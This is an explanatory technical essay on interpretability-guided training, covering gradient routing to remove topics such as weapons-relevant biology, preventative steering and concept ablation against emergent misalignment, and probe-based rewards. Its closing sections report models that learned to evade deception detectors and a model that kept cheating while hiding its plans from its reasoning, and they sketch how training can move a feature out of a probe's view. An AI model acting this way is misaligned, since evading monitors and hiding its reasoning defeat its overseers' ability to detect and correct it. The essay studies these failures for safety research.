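To claim that a flag is the only copy of a concept the model uses, an engineer would need to show that the model fails without the flag and that any readable traces of the concept elsewhere have no effect. Testing whether the model fails without the flag requires removing the flag's information rather than forcing it on or off, for instance by holding it halfway between the two at every layer. It also requires knowing how badly the model should do if the concept were completely gone.

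Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, worked out such a reference level for a toy problem. Their networks compressed colours into four or five numbers and then reconstructed the colours. Using about 83 labelled examples per network, they trained the networks to place red on the first dimension, then deleted all the weights that write to or read from it. If a network retained no information about red, its output might be a random colour, with red, green and blue values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average squared error on pure red would be 1/3. The measured error rose from 0 to 0.33 in one design and 0.34 in another, as expected if no usable copy was left.

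In the first design, deleting the dimension also raised the error on cyan by 0.34, so the network had been using that dimension for cyan too. The second design added a penalty that pushed other colours away from the dimension, and deleting it left cyan intact. These figures come from networks that Fraser and Wielopolski picked as the most selective among the best of 60. Such networks also have hardly any room for a second copy of a feature, unlike a stream of 3,072 dimensions.

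A similar test for Phi-3 Mini could use sentences in which "python" means the snake half the time and the programming language the other half. With the animal and programming flags held halfway, a model with no other source for the distinction would pick the right meaning about half the time. A better result would mean that the model still had a copy of the distinction or could work it out again from the surrounding words.

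For the second part, the engineer would erase the concept from the other 3,056 dimensions, layer by layer, while holding the flags at their normal values. Otherwise the erasure could change the flags, because the model calculates them from those dimensions. If the model's answers did not change, the traces that Ye and Cui's probes found would be readable but unused while the flags work. Erasing the traces with the flags held halfway would then show whether the traces can serve as a backup. LEACE could erase them, although it would miss traces that only a nonlinear reader can use.

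Even if a flag passed both tests, it would be the only copy of just one narrow piece of information, whether the reply calls for knowledge of dogs. The knowledge itself, such as what dogs eat or how they behave, would still be in the weights. To make that knowledge removable, an engineer would have to control during training where the model stores it, which a method called gradient routing aims to do.

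## Routing training updates so that knowledge lands in chosen weights

During ordinary training, every example can change every weight, so knowledge of a topic can end up anywhere in the network. Gradient routing limits which weights certain examples can change. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) let labelled examples of a topic update only a chosen part of the network, and deleted that part after training. This deletion removes the knowledge if the rest of the network has not learned the topic.

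### One masked training step

Each example i carries a mask mᵢ, with one number for every weight, and the training update becomes

θ ← θ − η Σᵢ mᵢ ⊙ ∇Lᵢ(θ)

Here θ is the weights, η is the learning rate, ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. A mask of all ones gives ordinary training, and a zero in the mask stops that example from changing the corresponding weight.

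Suppose a model's output is a + b, where a is an ordinary weight and b is reserved for the topic. The correct output on the topic is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − a − b)². Earlier labelled examples have raised b to 0.6, while a is still 0. The next training step contains one labelled and one unlabelled example of the topic. The output is 0.6 on both, so each example gives a gradient of −0.4 for each weight. The labelled example has the mask (0, 1) and the unlabelled one has (1, 1).

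With η = 0.25, a rises by 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 and b by 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The output is now 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, and deleting b would leave 0.1. Without masks, a would have risen by 0.2.

Cloud and colleagues apply their masks inside backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients by working backwards from the loss. For any value v inside the network, the routed gradient is

g(v) = Σᵤ α(v, u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v

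where u runs over the values computed directly from v, and g is 1 at the loss itself. The mask weight α(v, u) can differ between examples, and setting every α to 1 gives ordinary backpropagation. Blocking a path this way also changes the gradients of all earlier weights on that path. The forward pass stays the same, so the whole network still takes part in each prediction.

### California in one dimension, and a model without trees

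In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model on educational web text and tied the token "California" to dimension 0 of the residual stream. Wherever "California" was the next token, they blocked gradients through every other dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18.

After training, the researchers compared dimension 0 with each token's unembedding vector. "California" was the closest match, and "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" were also near the top, although they had not routed those tokens. Adding one number to dimension 0 made the model write about California. The experiment placed a feature in a chosen dimension, but the researchers did not test for copies elsewhere. Copies could easily exist, because training on all other tokens, including "Sacramento", used the whole stream as usual.

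To remove a topic, the researchers trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees, forests or woodland. They added 64 neurons to each of five MLP layers and routed the updates from tokens typical of the tree stories to these neurons. For the most typical tokens, the original neurons in those layers had a mask weight of −0.75, which reverses their update and pushes them away from the right prediction. After training, the researchers deleted the added neurons and fine-tuned the model very briefly on 64 other stories to repair general damage.

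After the deletion, the model left gaps in its sentences. Given the start of a story about a kind girl, it wrote, "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy." Adding and deleting neurons without routing had almost no effect, so the gaps came from the routing. Preliminary measurements suggest that the reversed updates moved the topic rather than suppressing it, because the model predicted the routed tokens better than a model that had never seen tree stories. Suppression would have made its predictions worse.

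Cloud and colleagues also tried a 0.7-billion-parameter model, routing 20 tokens such as "virus" and "genome" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts chosen for their relevance to weapons and by 1.94 on general web text, so the neurons had also been helping to predict general text. The researchers then fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on general text and retrained it on two of the biology texts. The damage specific to biology became visible only after this further training, when the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology, compared with 0.03 on general text.

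### Why unlabelled examples use the reserved part

The simplest way to keep knowledge out of a model is data filtering, which removes texts on the topic before training. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered out harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This reduced a model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 percent relative to chance. But filtering needs good labels, because the model learns from any text the filter misses.

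In the tree experiment, gradient routing removed more than filtering did whenever some tree stories were unlabelled. Cloud and colleagues call their explanation absorption. Labelled examples first build features for the topic in the reserved part. These features also activate on unlabelled examples and improve the predictions there, leaving less error for the ordinary weights to correct. In the worked example, if b had started at 0 instead of 0.6, the same step would have raised a by 0.25 instead of 0.1.

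Active neurons also receive larger updates to their output weights, so the reserved part can learn more from unlabelled text. In this kind of absorption, the model's reserved weights do most of the learning from examples that nobody routed to them. Feature absorption in SAEs is a different effect, in which one dictionary entry takes over part of another's direction.

Results with a method called DEMix support the explanation. DEMix gives each kind of text its own set of MLP layers and activates only one set at a time. Unlabelled tree stories went through the ordinary set while the tree set was inactive, so the ordinary set had to learn about trees too. When any labels were missing, deleting the tree set no longer removed the model's knowledge of trees.

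### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic and several other institutions, introduces a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). SGTM calculates all gradients normally, then sets those of the protected weights to zero. It covers every layer and treats three groups of text differently.

| Training text | Reserved weights | Other weights |
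|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the topic | Learn | Take part but don't change |
| Labelled as something else | Switched off | Learn |
| Unlabelled | Learn | Learn |

Switching off the reserved weights on some ordinary text trains the model to work without them.

In the main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another that also lacked articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment (the strict filter).

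They converted each loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 95 percent means an ordinary model reaches the same loss with 5 percent of the computation. The last column shows how many million tokens of biology text each model needed in retraining to match the ordinary model on biology.

| Method | Biology (%) | Related topics (%) | General topics (%) | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 | 85 |
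| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 | 92 |
| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 5 | 92 |

SGTM made the model slightly worse at biology than either filter did, while preserving more of the related topics than the strict filter. The paper reports that SGTM reduced general performance by 5 percent in one place and 6 percent in another. The filtered models got better at general topics because they were trained on the remaining text with the same amount of computation.

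The retraining results suggest that little biology survived outside the reserved weights. A model treated with RMU, an earlier unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's activations on the unwanted topic, needed only 13 million tokens of biology to reach the ordinary model's level. A model trained with SGTM needed 92 million, about two thirds of all the biology in the dataset. A filtered model can also serve as a baseline in a search for leftover copies, since it has never seen most of the topic.

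Part of SGTM's resistance could have come from its weaker general performance, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early. All the models then started with the same loss on general topics. In this test, SGTM needed about as much retraining as the weak filter. Its biology loss fell faster at first, so some of the knowledge may have been easier to recover.

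The model was also poor at biology before the deletion, with a penalty of 85 percent. Its few reserved weights had apparently not learned the topic well, and the labelled articles could not update the others. Much of the "removed" biology was therefore never in the model. A looser version, with 256 reserved neurons per layer and fewer masked weights, had a penalty of only 30 percent before deletion and still had one of 88 percent afterwards. An engineer who wants a knowledgeable model and a safe one from the same training run would need something closer to this version.

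### What happens when labels are wrong

Wikipedia labels apply to whole articles, so articles with other labels can also contain biology. To control the labelling errors exactly, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They left part of the Spanish text unlabelled and compared the results with those from filtering.

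SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did at every labelling error rate above zero, and about the same or less when the labels were perfect. But the SGTM model was worse at English. When 1 percent of the Spanish text was unlabelled, it finished training with about the same English loss as the filtered model had after 80 percent of its training.

When 20 percent of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After deletion, it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on the English stories plus 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, about 0.7 percent of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the weights that remained. Leakage was higher in smaller models.

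The researchers also looked for absorption directly by measuring gradients in a trained model without applying masks. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text produced larger updates in the reserved weights than in the others, as expected if absorption occurs. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size alone can't explain why so little Spanish leaked. The direction of the updates probably matters too.

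### Tests with up to five billion parameters

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp each a small module in every MLP layer. In their main experiment, on a model with 800 million parameters, text on a topic always updated that topic's module but updated the general weights only half the time.

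With complete labels, deleting the modules worked about as well as filtering and took one training run instead of five. The removal also held up about as well as filtering when the model was retrained on roughly half a million tokens per topic. Routing was not essential for this, since training a model on filtered text and then adding a separate small adapter for each topic gave similar results.

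When half the training data had no labels, routing removed knowledge better than filtering or adapters did. Roland and colleagues scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss, so a lower score on the removed topics means less knowledge remained. On those topics, the routed model scored 0.60, while filtering and adapters both scored 0.85. Routed modules also combined better than adapters, since switching on all four routed modules left virology performance unchanged.

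By this score, removal became stronger as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the results closely followed those for filtering. But the researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above. In their accompanying blog post, Roland and colleagues caution that the score is relative. In absolute terms, larger models still predict the removed topics better than smaller ones.

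### When a topic cannot be separated

Gradient routing works only if the topic can be separated from what the model should keep. Suppose a general biology feature helps with both vaccines and weapons. If it stays in the ordinary weights, the model retains part of the unwanted ability. If it is moved into the reserved part, deleting that part also damages the model's work on vaccines. SGTM's 38 percent penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment may be partly due to this problem. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither filtering nor routing can separate them cleanly.

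Filtered models show how well a model can handle a topic without training on it. In another experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories but left out those about deadlines. It still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model did after 65 percent of its training. The routed model scored 0.61 after deletion. The filtered model presumably did this well because most of what it needed was ordinary English, which even perfect routing would leave in place.

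Before training, the engineer also has to choose the topic, label some examples and reserve enough capacity. Cloud and colleagues found the results sensitive to all of these choices and to the mask weights. Absorption can make up for some missing labels, but the controlled tests left labels out at random. A real classifier might instead miss every text that describes a dangerous method in unusual vocabulary. Features for those texts might then develop in the ordinary weights instead of the reserved part. Roland and colleagues list such systematic errors as an open question, along with how to train a routed model to follow instructions.

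Someone can still supply the deleted knowledge in a prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect this to work against SGTM as it does against filtering. The experiments on removing knowledge also measured mainly prediction loss, and a model that predicts text less accurately may still be able to help with a dangerous task.

Routing can also start after the main training. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) added removable neurons to finished models with up to 32 billion parameters, so that unwanted behaviour from further training would collect in them. Deleting the added neurons does not remove anything the original model had learned.

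## Choosing which features fine-tuning may change

Gradient routing limits which weights a training example can change. Engineers fine-tuning a finished model more often want to limit which features change, so that the model learns one thing from a dataset without learning the others. Researchers have tried adding the unwanted feature during training, removing it, filtering it out of each update, and rewarding the model for answers that a probe scores highly. Copies of a feature matter for all of these methods, because training can use any copy left free to change.

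### How narrow data changes broad traits

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about topics unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It mostly disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for dangerous sports can also cause it, according to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026).

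*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) considers two explanations for emergent misalignment. The bad data may be evidence about what kind of author the model is imitating, and the model's representation of that author affects its answers on every topic. Alternatively, the updates that help with the narrow task may happen to use directions that also control other behaviour.

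Nadaf looked for a representation of the author by having Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Since the answers were identical, differences in the activations reflected who the speaker was supposed to be. Nadaf extracted four directions for each of four subjects, and the resulting subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. Adding these directions to the model, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. Fine-tuning on bad data could therefore strengthen features that the model already has.

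The training method also affects how often a fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. When they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, 3.4 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 percent when they trained all the weights on the same data.

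### Adding the unwanted trait during training

In August 2025, Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. An engineer can extract one from a plain-language description of the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, give the steps for an "evil" vector. The model answers the same questions under a prompt that tells it to be evil and under one that tells it to be helpful. Another model checks that each prompt had the intended effect, and the researchers discard the questions where it did not. The vector at a given layer is the average difference in activations:

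e = (1/N) Σᵢ [h₊(qᵢ) − h₋(qᵢ)]

Here h₊(qᵢ) is the average activation over the evil answer to question i, and h₋(qᵢ) is the average over the helpful answer. Subtracting the vector from the activations of a finished model can suppress the trait. Preventative steering instead adds a positive multiple of the vector, but only during fine-tuning.

Steering a model toward an unwanted trait during training can prevent the model from learning it. Suppose the trait's strength is a + s, where a comes from the weights and s from steering. The training data shows the trait at strength 1, so the loss is ½(1 − a − s)². Without steering, training raises a from 0 to 1. With s = 1, the loss is already zero and a stays at 0, so the trait is absent when the steering stops. With s = 0.6, training raises a to 0.4, and the trait remains at that strength when the steering stops.

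Steering away from the trait during training should make it stronger afterward. With s = −1, the weights have to reach a = 2 to fit the data, so the trait is twice as strong once the steering stops. Drake and Eberstadt observed something similar when they trained a model on bad medical advice. Steering the model away from the misalignment direction during training raised the share of misaligned answers from about 24 to about 50 percent. The result held across three random seeds, and steering along random directions did not increase misalignment.

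Kaczér and colleagues compared preventative steering with four other defences on four datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from finished examples, steering was very effective at preventing misalignment, and the answers stayed coherent. But it stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the data. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for its own answers, steering could prevent the model from learning a harmless task at all, perhaps because a strongly steered model may rarely produce a good answer to reward.

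The best defence overall was to mix in ordinary instruction data, chosen by how much worse misaligned models predicted it than the aligned model did. For example, an answer with a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and an average loss of 1.5 under the misaligned ones would score about 0.5. Kaczér and colleagues added the highest-scoring answers, except refusals, which had scored well but made the trained model less coherent.

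A method that prevents all learning also prevents misalignment, so a fair test needs something useful for the model to learn from the same data. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, built nine such tests. In one, they translated bad advice about extreme sports into French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. Preventative steering was among the better existing methods across the nine tests, although the uncertainty was large.

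Riché and colleagues also replaced the fixed vector with a LoRA trained on the unwanted trait. They attached it during fine-tuning, kept it frozen, and discarded it afterwards. This suppressed the trait more strongly than preventative steering but kept less of the useful behaviour. Adjusting the LoRA's strength for each input kept about as much useful behaviour as steering and still suppressed the trait more.

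It is less clear whether the trait stays absent in every context. A related method, inoculation prompting, asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt and removes the request after training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained this way can look aligned on standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the training context. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that more of the behaviour returns when a prompt's activations are closer to those of the training prompt. Preventative steering could have the same problem, since the model also learns in a context it will not see later. *Conditional misalignment* left out preventative steering because companies rarely use it in production.

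### Waiting until training is over

An engineer could instead let the model learn everything and suppress the trait afterwards, but this has worked only partly. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. Steering the finished model towards honesty lowered the rate to 24.2 percent with one method and 20.8 percent with another. Drake and Eberstadt reduced the rate in a trained model from 21 to 10 percent by removing a misalignment direction from its activations. Steering a finished model can also affect unrelated abilities, and it must continue as long as the model is in use.

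Editing the weights after training did no better in Nadaf's experiments. One edit stopped the matrices that write to the residual stream from writing along the misalignment directions. Nadaf then added those directions back at increasing strengths. If the edit had removed the trait, restoring it should have required a higher strength than before. It required the same strength, and Nadaf could extract nearly the same directions from the edited model. But all the edits used the same method of converting directions in the activations into weight changes, and a better method might work.

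### Removing directions during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted feature while the model trains. The engineer chooses a set of directions and projects them out of the activations, as in an ordinary ablation. The gradients also pass through the projection, so training can't lower the loss by changing what the model writes along those directions at that point in the network. After training, the model runs without the projection.

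Drake and Eberstadt report that the method reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. The Qwen result used directions found by principal component analysis, which picks out the directions along which data varies most. However, according to Nadaf, finding the directions requires comparing the original model with one that has already become misaligned. An engineer would therefore have to run the harmful training once before preventing it.

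Nadaf avoided this by taking the directions from the model before fine-tuning. Projecting them out throughout fine-tuning lowered the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while projecting out the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 percent. Projecting out the chosen directions after training instead, while the model generated its answers, removed only about a third of the misalignment.

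Random directions have no effect because they miss the trait, but directions that capture it may also capture something the engineer wants to keep. Nadaf's projection stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice in its training data, and the score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. That loss was harmless, but Nadaf could not tell whether the projection had removed misalignment or a more general ability to play a character. The directions also overlapped considerably with one for the model's usual assistant persona. Removing that overlap left misalignment at zero, so the overlap does not explain the result.

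Riché and colleagues measured useful learning separately, and in their tests concept ablation did worse on average than preventative steering. Nadaf's results also come from a single preprint on one model.

### What training does with a second copy

Suppose a model has two copies of a trait, with strengths a and b, and later layers respond to their sum. The loss is ½(1 − a − b)², both copies start at 0, and training changes them equally fast. The table shows what happens when the engineer knows about only the first copy, and includes one case where the engineer knows about both.

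| Intervention during training | a | b | Trait afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Block weight updates to the first copy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Project out the first copy's activations | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Project out both copies' activations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add 1 to the first copy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Blocking or projecting out one copy leaves the model with the same error to correct, so training uses the other copy. Adding the trait removes the error, so neither copy has to change. Preventative steering can therefore work without a full list of copies, as long as later layers add the copies together. If some layers read only the second copy, adding to the first will not affect them, and training may still strengthen the second.

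Nadaf reports that *Persona Vectors* also tried penalising a trait's direction during training, and that the model came to represent the trait along other directions. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised changes to a small set of dictionary features that caused misalignment. This suppressed the misalignment at first and preserved the narrow task, but the misalignment could return with longer training. The paper traced its return to changes in earlier layers that bypassed the protected features.

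In Nadaf's experiments, removing the misalignment directions from the weight gradients instead of the activations also failed to prevent misalignment. With this intervention, 26.6 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7 percent without it. The comparison with the activation projection is imperfect because the gradient experiment trained fewer weight matrices.

The activation projection, by contrast, still worked after a second pass through the training data. Nadaf's directions may have included every copy that training could easily reach, or the projection may have made the bad data so hard to learn that the model learned little from it. Training for much longer, or with more trainable weights, could help distinguish these explanations.

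### Splitting an update into features

Goodfire's February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by the startup's chief scientist Thomas McGrath, proposed a more general approach called intentional design. The idea is to examine what a model would learn from each example, then choose which parts it should learn.

McGrath's example is a text in which the model does maths while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts would improve the model's maths and also make it talk like a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire computes a score for each dictionary feature:

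sᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ fᵢ(t) (dᵢ · gₜ)

Here fᵢ(t) is the feature's strength at token t, dᵢ is its direction, gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream, and T is the number of tokens. A negative score means strengthening the feature would lower the loss. If a feature has strength 2 at a token and dᵢ · gₜ is −0.3, that token contributes −0.6 to the sum.

In the pirate text, this revealed features for maths and pirate speech, but also for encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So". A person could then ask the model in ordinary language to stop talking like a pirate. A second language model could compare that request with the feature labels and select which changes to keep.

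The score is zero for any feature that is inactive on the text, even if training could activate it later. Dictionaries split and absorb features, so the entries labelled "pirate" may cover only part of what the model would learn.

An engineer who has a list of changes still needs a way to apply only some of them. McGrath writes that removing the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model learns the behaviour another way. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, he explained that components supporting pirate speech exist throughout the model. If an engineer blocks the gradient halfway through the model, training can use the components in later layers.

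McGrath claims that Goodfire has algorithms that can select changes without this problem, and that training has not bypassed them in the company's experiments so far. He does not describe the algorithms, so outside researchers can't test the claim. In the interview, he said the company was withholding some details for commercial reasons and in case the methods turned out to be dangerous.

### Rewards from a frozen copy

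Goodfire has published more about a second method, which uses a probe as a source of rewards. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used it to reduce how often Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT hallucinates, or makes up false claims. They first had a larger model with web search label factual claims as supported or false, then trained probes on Gemma's activations to find the false ones.

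When a probe flags a claim, the model gets a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct it. Two other probes score the retractions and corrections. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by ratings of how readable and relevant the response is. The reward probes read only the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new response, not those of the model being trained.

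Prasad and colleagues report 58 percent fewer hallucinations, with little change on standard benchmarks. This figure is for the whole system, which also generates 32 possible responses to each flagged claim and picks the best. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from the effect of the inserted corrections on what the model wrote next, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no further training, the original model produced roughly 31 percent fewer hallucinations. The result is therefore better evidence that the whole system works than that the reward can change a trait.

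### Can a model learn to hide from the probe?

Critics object that training against an interpretability tool may make the tool unreliable. Suppose an unwanted behaviour depends on the sum of two coordinates, h₁ + h₂, and a probe reads only h₁. The activation starts at (1, 0), and training penalises the probe's reading while still rewarding the behaviour. Moving the activation to (0, 1) lowers the reading to zero and leaves the behaviour unchanged. An engineer who saw the zero reading might conclude that the behaviour was gone.

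Spare capacity makes this easier. The subspace Nadaf extracted for each subject has four of the stream's 5,120 dimensions, which leaves plenty of room outside it. If a second copy of a representation already exists, training may not need to build a new one. Zvi Mowshowitz calls training against such detectors "the most forbidden technique," because developers could lose their means of noticing dangerous behaviour.

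McGrath agrees that sending gradients through a probe on the student is a bad idea, since the gradients show exactly how to change the activations to lower the reading. Running the probe on a frozen copy prevents this because the copy receives only the student's text, so changing the student's activations doesn't affect the reading unless the text changes too. The student's reward is also a single number, which contains much less information than gradients about how to fool the probe. McGrath argues that under these conditions, producing better answers was easier than learning to write text that fooled the probe.

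This protection also limits what a frozen copy can be used for, because its probe can't detect anything about the student that does not show in the text. If the student had a dangerous intention but wrote a harmless answer, the frozen model would process only the harmless answer. The student could also keep an unused copy of an unwanted feature, and the reward would not penalize it.

The evidence so far is mixed. Prasad and colleagues could compare their probes' judgements with web searches, and McGrath said the team never saw the student learn to fool the reward. According to Goodfire, the original probe could still detect hallucinations in the student's own activations after billions of tokens of training. When the team trained for too long, the answers became incoherent before the probe failed.

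*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that a probe could still detect toxicity after the researchers trained a model to prefer one answer over another, but that supervised fine-tuning with a probe made detection unreliable. They tested only one small model, with about a billion parameters. Toxicity and false claims are also relatively easy to check from the text, unlike hidden intentions.

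*The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that training against a deception detector in a realistic coding task kept some models honest, while others became deceptive in ways that evaded the detector. The Cognitive Revolution recounts that OpenAI had earlier found a related problem when it penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat in its reasoning. The model cheated less at first, but with more training the cheating returned and the plans no longer appeared in the reasoning.

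The case for selected updates is weaker than the case for frozen copies because Goodfire has not published the algorithm. If the training data keeps rewarding the unwanted behaviour, removing part of each update leaves the same error for the next update to correct. A successful method has to remove that error, as preventative steering does, or block every way training could reduce it. Researchers could test this publicly by training a model on data like the pirate text for much longer than usual, then searching for pirate speech with probes that were never used in training.

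McGrath said that nobody should use these methods on a frontier model yet, and Dan Balsam, also at Goodfire, would not currently recommend them for making a model less deceptive. Neel Nanda argues in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* that the research is worth doing, partly because nobody knows whether using these methods on frontier models would do more good than harm. He sees no imminent risk or benefit because the methods would be hard to fit into current training systems.

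McGrath suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Training needs fast tools, such as SAEs, while a final test could use slower ones, such as language models trained to interpret another model's activations. This helps only if the two sets of tools miss different things. Two probes trained on similar data may rely on the same copy of a feature, and if training has moved the feature elsewhere, both will miss it. McGrath acknowledges that the most successful tools are based on shared assumptions about how models represent features, which limits how independent such a test can be.
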